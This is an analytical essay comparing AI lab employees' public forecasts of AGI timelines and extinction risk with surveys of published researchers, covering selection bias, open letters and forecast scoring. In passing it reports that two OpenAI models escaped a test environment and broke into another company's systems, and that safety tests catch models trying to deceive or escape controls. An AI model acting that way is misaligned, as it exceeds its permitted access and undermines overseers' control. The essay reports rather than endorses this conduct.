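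Other insiders gave no number. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he did not know what probability to give literal extinction, but found the pace of progress "frankly terrifying". A few hours before Coxon's announcement, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, posted that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, and that he was "honestly not sure" (Slashdot, *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings*, 2026). Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

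### Dates from lab leaders, and the skeptics

Lab heads have talked more about dates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at Davos in January 2025 that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. The same year, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would "probably get developed" before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Both quotations appear in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was more cautious, telling reporters in London in March 2025 that he expected AGI to start emerging over the next five to ten years.

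Some insiders expect AGI to take longer or dismiss the danger. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who left in 2024, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told The Wall Street Journal in October 2024 that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." Gizmodo counts Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now heads Microsoft's AI division, as a non-believer because he called the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd". His remark isn't a forecast, since he could find the goal absurd and still expect others to reach it soon.

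These skeptics are prominent, and all three quotations predate the rapid progress of 2026. Ordinary lab researchers with low estimates are much harder to find in print. Of the current employees quoted in the September coverage, only Hubinger and Nanda gave a probability of extinction, and both put it at 10% or more. Neither a researcher who puts the risk at 1% nor a journalist has much reason to publicize that estimate.

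### Which figures can be compared

The first table lists the statements about risk beside the medians from ESPAI's 2023 round.

| Speaker or group | Date | Event | Time limit | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Sept. 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Above 10% |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Sept. 2026 | AI leads to human extinction | None | At least 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, formerly Google | Sept. 2026 | AI causes human extinction | None | 10% is "reasonable" |
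| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None | 25% |
| Jacob Coxon, formerly Anthropic | Sept. 2026 | AI kills everyone | End of the decade | None ("could") |
| Jason Wolfe, OpenAI | Sept. 2026 | Literal extinction | None | Does not know |
| Yann LeCun, then Meta | Oct. 2024 | AI threatens humanity | None | None (dismissed it) |
| ESPAI respondents | Late 2023 | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | None | Median 5% |
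| ESPAI respondents | Late 2023 | The same | 100 years | Median 5% |
| ESPAI respondents | Late 2023 | The same, through loss of control | None | Median 10% |

Hubinger's event is narrower than ESPAI's in two ways. It leaves out futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their fate, and it leaves out everything after the next ten years. For anyone whose beliefs are consistent:

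P(extinction within 10 years) ≤ P(extinction at any time) ≤ P(extinction or severe disempowerment at any time)

The probability someone gives a narrow event is a minimum for any wider event that contains it. If Hubinger gives more than 10% to the first probability, he must give more than 10% to the third, which puts him above ESPAI's general median of 5%. The same reasoning applies to Nanda. It would not work for a low number, because someone who gave extinction within ten years 3% could give the ESPAI event any probability from 3% up, which might be below or above the median.

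As Nolan notes, Hubinger's estimate is close to ESPAI's 10% median for loss of control. But his estimate covers only deaths within ten years, so he is probably much more pessimistic than the median respondent to that question.

Hubinger and Nanda are still not outliers among published authors. In 2023, 47% of those who got the general question answered 10% or more, so both men would be in the more worried half. Their position within that half is unclear because each gave only a lower bound. ESPAI had no ten-year question, so we can't tell from it how many authors would have agreed with Hubinger about that period. The dates are also almost three years apart, and some of the 2023 respondents may have changed their minds since.

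Amodei's 25% is the highest figure in the table and the least comparable. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) repeats the figure and notes that "doom" covers several paths to catastrophe, including terrorists using AI to design weapons. A disaster that killed millions would be a really bad outcome without being extinction or permanent disempowerment, so Amodei could give 25% to a really bad outcome and 5% to the extinction or disempowerment in ESPAI's question. Axios also says that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty. That may be equally true of the many survey respondents who answered with a round 10%.

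The statements about timelines are harder to line up, as few of them come with a probability.

| Speaker or group | Date | Event | Time limit | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Jan. 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 | None ("will") |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 2025 | AGI | Jan. 2029 | "Probably" |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Mar. 2025 | AGI starts to emerge | 2030 to 2035 | None |
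| Andrej Karpathy, formerly OpenAI | Oct. 2025 | AGI | About 2035 | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | 2025 | "Rapid progress" in AI | 2030 | 23% |
| ESPAI respondents | Late 2023 | HLMI | 2027 | 10% |
| ESPAI respondents | Late 2023 | HLMI | 2047 | 50% |

The panel in the fifth row included computer scientists, economists and people from industry. In its "rapid progress" scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer.

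Amodei's forecast and ESPAI's 10% estimate both have a deadline of 2027. Amodei said flatly that it would happen, so he presumably thought it more likely than not, which puts him at least 40 percentage points above ESPAI. Part of the gap exists because the two forecasts describe different events. HLMI requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, while Amodei twice said "almost". That difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

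Hassabis's range falls 12 to 17 years before ESPAI's date of 2047. Changing the question format alone moved ESPAI's date by 17 years, so much of the gap could come from differences in the questions. The lab leaders also disagree with each other. Amodei's earliest date and Hassabis's latest are nine years apart.

### The *Pacing the Frontier* letter

The largest public statement by lab employees, *Pacing the Frontier*, was published on July 28, 2026, and contains no estimates. Its only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. It came a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

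By signing, an employee endorses that request and the short argument before it. The argument includes the claims that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of AI's abilities growing faster than people can understand or control. Signers don't commit to a date, a probability or a slowdown now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they don't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

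In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises the letter's wording because people can sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. He also takes the letter as unmistakable evidence that many lab employees are terrified. These claims contradict each other, because if people with different views of the risks can sign, a signature can't show that the signer is terrified.

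The signers' comments support this. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary but thought it negligent not to have a plan. A third OpenAI employee, Vie McCoy, opposed stopping and looked forward to "a thousand beautiful futures". These three might give very different answers in a survey about extinction risk.

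akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (2026), a copy of the list from launch day, has 1,134 signers. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The other 18 came from smaller labs such as Thinking Machines and Inherent, and from Microsoft and Amazon. By August 2 the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

Mowshowitz reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures on the evening of July 28 by each company's headcount on LinkedIn.

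| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Fraction who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

These fractions are rough because the headcounts cover all staff, and the signers include a recruiter and an account executive as well as chief scientists. If a third of Anthropic's staff did research and every signer were a researcher, 29% of its researchers would have signed, so the true rate for researchers is probably between 10% and 29%. The Google headcount is far too small to cover the whole company, yet some signers work outside DeepMind, such as in Google Cloud, so DeepMind's own rate may be below 1.9%.

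Even so, Anthropic's staff were clearly much more likely to sign, making up 21% of the employees in Trask's count but half of the signers. Most of the insiders who publicly supported Coxon in September also worked there. Readers who take these people as typical of lab staff are mostly hearing from one company, which Coxon describes as the more worried of the two he worked for.

The letter is also not independent of the September statements, because Coxon, Hubinger, Nanda, Wolfe and Amodei had all signed it in July. Counting the letter and the posts as separate evidence therefore counts some people twice.

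### Who speaks, and whom the public hears

A survey team decides whom to invite, and can count those who don't reply. Public statements have no invitation list. If a fraction *p* of lab researchers are very worried, and worried researchers speak out at a rate *a* while the others do so at a rate *b*, then the share of worried people among those who speak is:

p × a / [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

If 20% of the 2,000 researchers in the earlier example are very worried, and 5% of them speak publicly compared with 0.5% of the others, the public hears from 20 worried researchers and 8 others. Worried researchers would then be 71% of the speakers but only 20% of the staff. Nobody knows the real rates, but a tenfold difference is easy to believe when one group thinks lives are at stake and the other thinks there is nothing to report. For surveys such as ESPAI, even a twofold difference in response rates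 seemed fairly large.

Some of the selection is deliberate. Palisade's project exists to let people worried about AI address the public directly, and Zeteo set out to list nine experts who were warning about it. Neither claims to describe lab staff as a whole, but a reader who sees one worried employee after another may assume these employees are typical.

Attention also affects which employees' views the public sees. When Zeteo collected the posts, Hubinger's estimate had 40.2 million views, while Wolfe's reply, in which he declined to give a number, had 506,000. Hubinger is more senior and posted three hours earlier, which explains some of the difference, but his post also included a number that fits in a headline.

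The attention a warning gets also depends on when it is made. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's posts, which drew over 100 million views, with earlier resignations. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million, though both gave similar warnings. Lichtenberg attributes the difference partly to growing public hostility to data centers and partly to a cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep seeing it. Cascades can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so a hundredfold rise in views since February is not evidence that concern inside the labs rose nearly as much.

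Most lab employees have said nothing in public, and their silence is hard to interpret. Some may think the risk is small. Others may have no number in mind, like Wolfe, or prefer to argue their case inside the company, or worry about their jobs. Coxon claims that executives and senior researchers choose measured words for the press and express more fear in private conversations, which outsiders can't check. If he is right, public statements understate concern.

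The letter provides firmer evidence that people hold back. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, so their employees risked little by agreeing, yet 267 of the first 1,134 signers (24%) withheld their names. Employees reluctant to be seen supporting a request their own chief executive has signed would presumably be more reluctant to publish their own estimate of the chance of extinction, whether it was 1% or 50%.

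## Whether lab staff forecast better or differ for other reasons

Most lab employees whose forecasts are public expect faster progress than ESPAI's respondents did. They may know something that other researchers don't, in which case their forecasts deserve extra weight. But they may also have expected rapid progress before they joined, have picked up the view from colleagues, or profit from expressing it. All of these explanations could be partly true, and only a record of past forecasts can show how much extra weight lab employees' forecasts deserve.

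### Four explanations

The first explanation is that lab staff have access to models before the public does and know what their company plans to train next. Field and colleagues note that OpenAI spent six months on safety work and improvements before releasing GPT-4. An employee who used the model in those months could have predicted developments over the following half-year far better than a professor could. Her advantage in making predictions about 2047 would have been much smaller, because nobody has seen the systems that will exist then.

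Hiring could produce the same gap even if lab staff had no inside knowledge. People who think AI will soon transform the world have a stronger reason to apply to a lab than people who find the idea silly, so staff would differ from other researchers on their first day. They could still be right, since someone who committed her career to language models in 2018 judged the technology well and may do so again.

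Critics of the labs usually explain the difference by incentives. Employees who own shares in their company gain when investors expect rapid progress, and one startup founder told Field and colleagues that labs need to raise another $20 billion every year. How money would affect estimates of risk is less clear, because a warning can make a product sound powerful but can also invite regulation. Academics have incentives too, since a professor whose research would become pointless if machines took over the field has some reason to doubt that they will.

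Workplace culture could widen the gap between lab and academic forecasts. Lab scientists told the interviewers that they regularly discuss AI improving itself, while a PhD student feared that raising the subject would make her look like a crackpot. If people's forecasts drift toward what their colleagues consider sensible, then lab forecasts are too early, academic forecasts are too late, or both.

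The table shows how each explanation would play out if it were the only one at work.

| Test | Access | Hiring | Incentives | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts before and after joining a lab | Change once the person sees unreleased work | Stay the same | Become more favorable to the company | Move toward colleagues' forecasts |
| Anonymous and signed forecasts | Match | Match | Signed ones favor the company more | Signed ones are closer to the group's view |
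| After leaving the lab | The advantage fades within months | Stay the same | Change once the person has no shares | Drift toward new colleagues' forecasts |
| When the lab releases its model | Outsiders catch up | The gap remains | The gap remains | The gap remains |
| Accuracy | Better, mainly over the next year or so | Depends on whether the original belief was right | Errors favor the company | Colleagues make the same errors |

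Surveying the same people before and after they join a lab would be especially useful. If their forecasts didn't change, hiring would explain the gap. Otherwise, the cause could be any of the other three, and the researcher would need to check whether the new forecasts were more accurate than the old ones.

Nobody seems to have run such a study, but some evidence suggests that access doesn't fully explain the difference. Anthropic and OpenAI both build frontier models, yet Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely as OpenAI's to sign the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development. A gap that large between two companies with similar access suggests a difference in hiring or culture, although signing a letter isn't a forecast. In Anthropic's survey, staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about the next few years. If staff were mainly reporting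 what they had seen in unreleased models, one might expect the two groups to disagree about the present as well.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* adds that people with similar training who work in the same organizations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. If so, people can share a culture and have access to the same information and still disagree.

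### Asking outsiders what a lab could build

Inside access to frontier labs should matter most for ESPAI's questions about particular tasks, because they ask what a leading lab could build within a year if it chose to. An exact answer requires knowing what those labs have, including models they haven't released.

This definition of "feasible" also makes the forecasts hard to score. A lab may be able to do a task but never try, or may do it and tell nobody, so the lack of a public success is only weak evidence that the task is infeasible. A public success shows that the task was already feasible somewhat earlier, because the definition allows a lab up to a year to do the work. Levermore (2023), a researcher at Rethink Priorities who scored the 2016 survey, therefore subtracted a year. He counted a task that a lab had publicly achieved by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey,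 as feasible within five and a half years.

### The forecasts about mathematics

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked respondents when an AI given a list of famous open mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, would be able to solve one "without more input from humans". Their averaged forecast reached a 50% chance in 2050, after 27 years, which was the longest wait for any of the 39 tasks.

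On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal system had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The problem is whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down even when the motion starts out smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that they can, along with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

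OpenAI's setup for the attempt was close to the survey's wording. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the company had the model work on all six remaining Millennium problems. It started with about 100 copies working as agents and increased to 10,000, which exchanged 2.7 million messages. The agents had a proof after about 88 hours.

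Whether the agents worked "without more input from humans" is less certain. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls them autonomous but also says they worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. The result fits the wording if the mathematicians only chose the problems and started the run, but not if they suggested approaches along the way. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) quotes an account in which OpenAI says it launched the agents and "the agents arrived at their resolution", which suggests that they met the condition.

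A dispute over earlier human work complicates this a little. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. But The Pioneer reports that OpenAI cannot rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. This matters a great deal for credit but less for the survey question, because every model learns from human mathematics before people hand over the list, and the question concerns what they contribute afterward.

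The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is more famous but doesn't fit the wording. It was on OpenAI's list in September, but the proof came from Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude in November. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is a great achievement for AI-assisted mathematics, but a mathematician contributed ideas throughout.

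The survey's other question about research mathematics had a forecast of 22 years, or 2045. Its full wording requires AI to prove theorems publishable in top journals "routinely and autonomously", and to generate those theorems too. Grace and colleagues' summary mentions only the proving, which might sound like something AI has now done. But people had posed both the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis long before, so neither proof meets the requirement to generate the theorem. The 2045 date now looks much too late, but these two results don't settle the question.

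| Result in 2026 | Long-standing problem, no more human input (forecast: 2050) | Publishable theorems, routine and self-generated (forecast: 2045) |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, OpenAI's agents | Probably met | Not met |
| Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge with Claude | Not met | Not met |

If the Navier–Stokes proof counts, AI did in less than three years what the survey's respondents expected to take 27. By Levermore's method of subtracting a year, the task became feasible within about two years. The forecast did not rule this out, since a curve that reaches 50% in 2050 can include some chance of success by 2026. But the respondents expected this task to be the last of the 39 that AI would manage, so they were wrong about the order as well as the date.

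### Did lab staff see it coming?

The published researchers' mistake would favor lab staff only if lab staff had forecast better, and no group of them answered the same question in 2023. The closest thing to an inside forecast is what Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said he and his colleagues had expected just before the result. Of the six problems, he said "we didn't expect it to solve any", according to The Pioneer. They had access to the model and were still too pessimistic about what it would do within the week. But Brown said this afterward, when surprise also made the result sound more impressive.

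Access gave OpenAI's staff some advantage. OpenAI says it tried the problems partly because its internal model had improved so sharply, which outsiders couldn't have known, and partly because of a rumor among mathematicians that two Millennium problems had been solved. The model had been in training only since late August, so the public learned of its abilities within a few weeks.

Meanwhile, Buckmaster and Alpöge had made their own breakthrough on August 15, according to Willison. Knowing the subject can help a forecaster as much as knowing the model. That summer, one of the two, a university professor, probably had a better idea than most lab staff of how close AI-assisted mathematics was to this result, although his collaborator worked at a lab.

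### What authors got right or expected too soon

Published authors have not always been too cautious. Levermore checked the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey and judged that AI had publicly achieved 10 of them by February 2023. He estimated from the respondents' probabilities that they had expected about nine.

| Task in the 2016 survey | Years until an even chance | Achieved by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
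| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 | Yes |
| Answer factual questions better than experts | 5 | Yes |
| Beat the best human players at *Angry Birds* | 4 | No |
| Beat the best human players at *StarCraft* | 5 | No |
| Fold laundry as well as people | 5.5 | No |
| Write simple Python code | 10 | Yes |
| Transcribe speech as well as people | 10 | Yes |

The surveyed researchers gave eight tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within five and a half years, and four did. Another six tasks became feasible sooner than expected. Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics. Some of the game tasks that appear unmet may have been feasible, since a lab that could have mastered *Angry Birds* may have chosen to work on other things.

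Levermore also calculated a Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy. For *N* forecasts, where p<sub>k</sub> is the probability given to event *k* and o<sub>k</sub> is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score is:

B = [(p<sub>1</sub> − o<sub>1</sub>)² + (p<sub>2</sub> − o<sub>2</sub>)² + … + (p<sub>N</sub> − o<sub>N</sub>)²] / N

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. The 2016 respondents scored 0.21. If they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner, they would have scored 0.29, so a group that expected faster progress would have done worse over those years.

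The authors' score of 0.21 is only slightly better than a guess made without knowing which tasks would happen. Someone who expected nine of the 32 to happen could have given each a 28% chance and scored 0.22. The authors judged the overall pace well but were only slightly better than that guess at picking the tasks. Levermore's scoring was slightly harsh, though, because he rounded any probability between 10% and 49% down to 10%.

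Later rounds of the survey also suggest that some of the 2016 dates were too early. In the journal version, Grace and colleagues find that the forecasts for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later since 2016. Part of that shift is automatic, because respondents count years from the day they answer. A task expected by 2019 therefore gets a later date in 2023 even if a machine has already done it.

### Forecasting panels in 2025 and 2026

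Epoch AI checked how well 421 people had predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through the social media or newsletter of the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress. Nearly three quarters had some experience in AI, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Their timelines were much closer to those of the lab leaders than to those of ESPAI's respondents.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
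|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software issues | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: extremely hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
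| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. They were further off on the wider effects of AI. They expected about half the actual revenue and three times the actual public concern.

Epoch AI compared people within the group who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. Those with earlier dates predicted faster progress on benchmarks, but the two camps were about equally accurate overall. Those with later dates did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be chance. A year of good forecasts therefore couldn't show which camp was right about HLMI, and a one-year contest between lab staff and professors probably couldn't either.

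Experts on another panel were too cautious about coding. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late-2025 survey of its panel about the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

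This apparent five-year error rests on a test set of only 15 problems, as a commenter on the post pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, whereas 14% would have been about two. Earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. With so few problems, five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%. The experts were probably too pessimistic, but a difference of three problems is weak evidence of how far off they were.

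A longer-range forecast was also too slow. In 2022, the institute asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Experts said 2030 and superforecasters said 2035, but a Google system did it in July 2025, Gizmodo reports. Neither panel separates out the forecasts of lab employees, so these errors show that experts can underestimate the pace of AI progress, but not that lab employees would have predicted earlier dates.

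### Insiders' own dates

Few of the lab leaders' predictions have reached their deadlines, but one of Elon Musk's has. Musk, whose company xAI trains frontier models, predicted in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo. By then, the best score on OSWorld, which tests computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document, was 72.6%. A system that fails more than a quarter of these tasks is not more intelligent than any human in the ordinary sense. Musk made this mistake despite having access to his own company's models.

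In January 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at "almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. No system had plainly met that description by early December 2026, but the prediction has until the end of 2027 to come true. AI's mathematical results in 2026 make it look more plausible than it did to many people when he made it, but mathematics is only one subject, and it is unusual because a computer can check the answers.

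To score the prediction fairly, someone will have to decide what "almost all things" covers. If it includes wiring a house and folding laundry, both on ESPAI's list of tasks, Amodei's prediction is much less likely to come true than if he meant only work done on a computer. He also gave no probability. If he was 90% sure, his Brier score will be 0.01 if he is right and 0.81 if he is wrong. If he was 60% sure, it will be 0.16 or 0.36. Readers who score him later could choose the meaning and probability that suit their view of him.

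Sam Altman's date for artificial general intelligence is January 2029, and Demis Hassabis's range runs to 2035, so neither forecast can be scored yet. Of the two people whose forecasts can be scored, Musk expected too much within a year and Brown expected too little within a week. Two errors in opposite directions can't establish a general bias, but they show that working with the newest models doesn't guarantee a good forecast.

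### When a good guess becomes a track record

When many people make predictions, some will be right by luck. Someone who predicted in 2023 that AI would soon solve a Millennium problem would now look like a good forecaster, but may only have been lucky. If 100 lab employees each answered five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, about three of them would get all five right, and journalists would naturally want to interview those three.

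A track record needs questions and probabilities written down in advance, it needs to include the failures, and its questions shouldn't all depend on the same thing. The Navier–Stokes proof and the Riemann proof both followed from rapid improvement in AI's mathematical reasoning, so a person who foresaw that improvement would be right twice because of one insight. The same person might have wrongly expected robots to be folding laundry by 2020. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and the shortage is worse for lab staff, who have rarely answered a common set of questions.

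### From capabilities to extinction

Even a long record on capabilities would not show that someone is good at estimating the risk of extinction. One route to extinction has three steps: AI becomes extremely capable, people lose control of it, and the loss of control kills everyone. The probability of this route is:

P(capable) × P(loss of control, if capable) × P(extinction, if control is lost)

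Benchmark results test a forecaster's judgment only on the first step, whether extremely capable AI is developed. Suppose two people both give that a 90% chance this century. The first person gives the remaining two steps 40% and 50%, for a total risk of 18%. The second gives them 5% and 10%, for a total of 0.45%. Both could have predicted every benchmark result correctly and still differ by a factor of 40 in their estimates of total risk.

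Epoch AI's check shows that accuracy in forecasting capability does not always extend even to forecasting the risk ratings a company gives its own models. The 421 forecasters also predicted whether OpenAI would raise its ratings in several areas during 2025, and OpenAI did so in three areas that could be scored.

| OpenAI's risk rating | Median probability of an increase | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
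| Model autonomy, from low to medium | 65% | Increased |
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | Increased |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, from medium to high | 30% | Increased |

These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, but three questions are too few to judge anyone by. The largest miss was on the higher rating, which a model could reach in either of two ways. Many forecasters doubted that models could invent truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they were wrong not to expect models to give people with only basic training meaningful help in making such weapons.

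Lab staff may still know more than outsiders about the second step. Safety researchers see how unreleased models behave in tests, including attempts to deceive or escape controls, and some of that evidence never becomes public. This is a reason to listen to their arguments and ask what they have seen, but it doesn't show that their probabilities are accurate, because nobody has been able to check them against an outcome.

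Waiting to see whose forecast of human extinction is right will not help much either. Nobody would be left to compare the forecasts if extinction happened, and survival is only weak evidence against a small risk. For example, one forecaster might put the risk at 10% over a decade, spread evenly, which implies about a 99% chance of surviving any given year, while another puts it at zero. A reader who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right should favor the second by 50.3% to 49.7% after a year of survival, and by about 53% to 47% after the whole decade.

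## Sampling methods that can reach lab staff

Lab staff have rarely answered the same forecasting questions as other researchers, partly because author lists include so few of them. Each of the other sampling methods reaches some people whom author lists miss but adds its own bias.

| Method | Lab staff it can add | Lab staff it still misses | Bias it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference speaker lists | People who give talks but don't publish | People who do neither | Favors staff whose employers let them speak |
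| Invited panel | Well-known people with no recent paper | People unknown outside the company | Reflects the organizers' idea of an expert |
| Contributor lists in model reports | Engineers who built a released model | Recent hires and staff of labs that name nobody | Favors people with large roles on flagship models |
| Referrals | People known only to their colleagues | People with few contacts | Friends often think alike |
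| Surveys run by a lab | Potentially the whole staff | Everyone at other labs | Staff may answer with their employer in mind |

### Adding speakers to authors

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, looked for AI experts among authors and presenters at 21 conferences held in 2023 or 2024. In Pew's *Q&A* on the survey, senior researcher Brian Kennedy explains that the conferences covered business, ethics, health care, finance and government as well as technical research. Pew could therefore invite a lab employee who had spoken at a business conference but had not written a paper, though that person might know more about selling models than training them. The wider list also partly addresses Margaret Mitchell's complaint that ESPAI left out the leading ethics conferences.

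Pew surveyed only experts living in the United States so it could compare them with the American public. This excluded the staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters. Pew also left the experts' answers unweighted because nobody knows the makeup of the AI expert population. Kennedy says the results represent only the people who responded.

### A panel that went looking for lab staff

The Forecasting Research Institute tried more directly to recruit lab staff for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has answered a survey about once a month since June 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report inviting computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. They wanted the prominent experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult, rather than AI researchers as a whole. They ask panelists for dates, quantities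 and probabilities, whereas Pew asked for opinions.

The team looked for lab staff in lists of the people who had built recent models. It ranked labs in two ways, by the computing power behind their models and by their scores on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers. In each ranking, it sought ten core contributors from each of the top five labs and six from each of the next ten. The target was 220 people in total, and the team found 209.

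Lists of this kind include people whose only public credit is a line in a model report, and they could also help measure how many lab staff appear on author lists. But a report gives names without addresses, and some of the people named will have changed jobs. Inviting the same number of people from each lab also overrepresents small labs. If ten researchers are invited from a lab of 100 and ten from a lab of 1,000, a researcher at the smaller lab is ten times as likely to be invited. Correcting for this would require staff counts that the labs don't publish.

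In all, 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in industry, 68 economists and 119 policy experts. Of the industry group, 20 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the chipmaker Nvidia. Those 20 made up 6% of the panel, and the share is slightly lower if Nvidia's staff are excluded.

Industry staff were much harder to recruit than the other groups. The next table sorts people by how the team first found them, so its numbers differ from those above, which sort people by current job.

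| Group | On the full invitation list | Took part | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

Most people on the industry list worked at other well-funded AI companies, such as Waymo and Databricks, but lab staff also had a low response rate. Murphy and colleagues separately tracked staff of the labs behind the 20 models trained with the most computing power. They made up 18% of the original invitation list and 8% of respondents to the first survey, which implies that they were about 40% as likely to respond as everyone else. The estimate is rough because the respondents included people whom the team invited later. Still, it suggests that lab staff may be even less willing to answer than the industry researchers whom ESPAI invited.

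The team corrected for this by raking, a method that adjusts respondents' weights until the sample matches several targets at once, such as age, region and employer. Raking raised the labs' share from 8% to 16%, roughly doubling each lab employee's weight. Murphy and colleagues report that the weights did not substantially change any result. But weighting gives more influence to the lab staff who answered, which corrects the sample only if those who didn't answer would have said much the same. If lab staff who join a forecasting panel are more cautious than their colleagues, the extra weight makes the labs look more cautious than they are.

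A second project from the institute had the same difficulty. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) recruited industry staff from frontier labs and heavily funded startups. They contacted 4,866 experts of all kinds, and 30 industry professionals completed the survey, 27 of whom met the team's criteria. The survey paid $100 an hour but took eight hours on average, which would discourage most people. The industry group was too small to reweight, so Karger and colleagues say its results describe only the people they recruited.

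### Asking participants for names

LEAP also asked its participants to recommend others. Each could name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, a sensible precaution against recruiting only their friends. The recommendations led to 172 more invitations.

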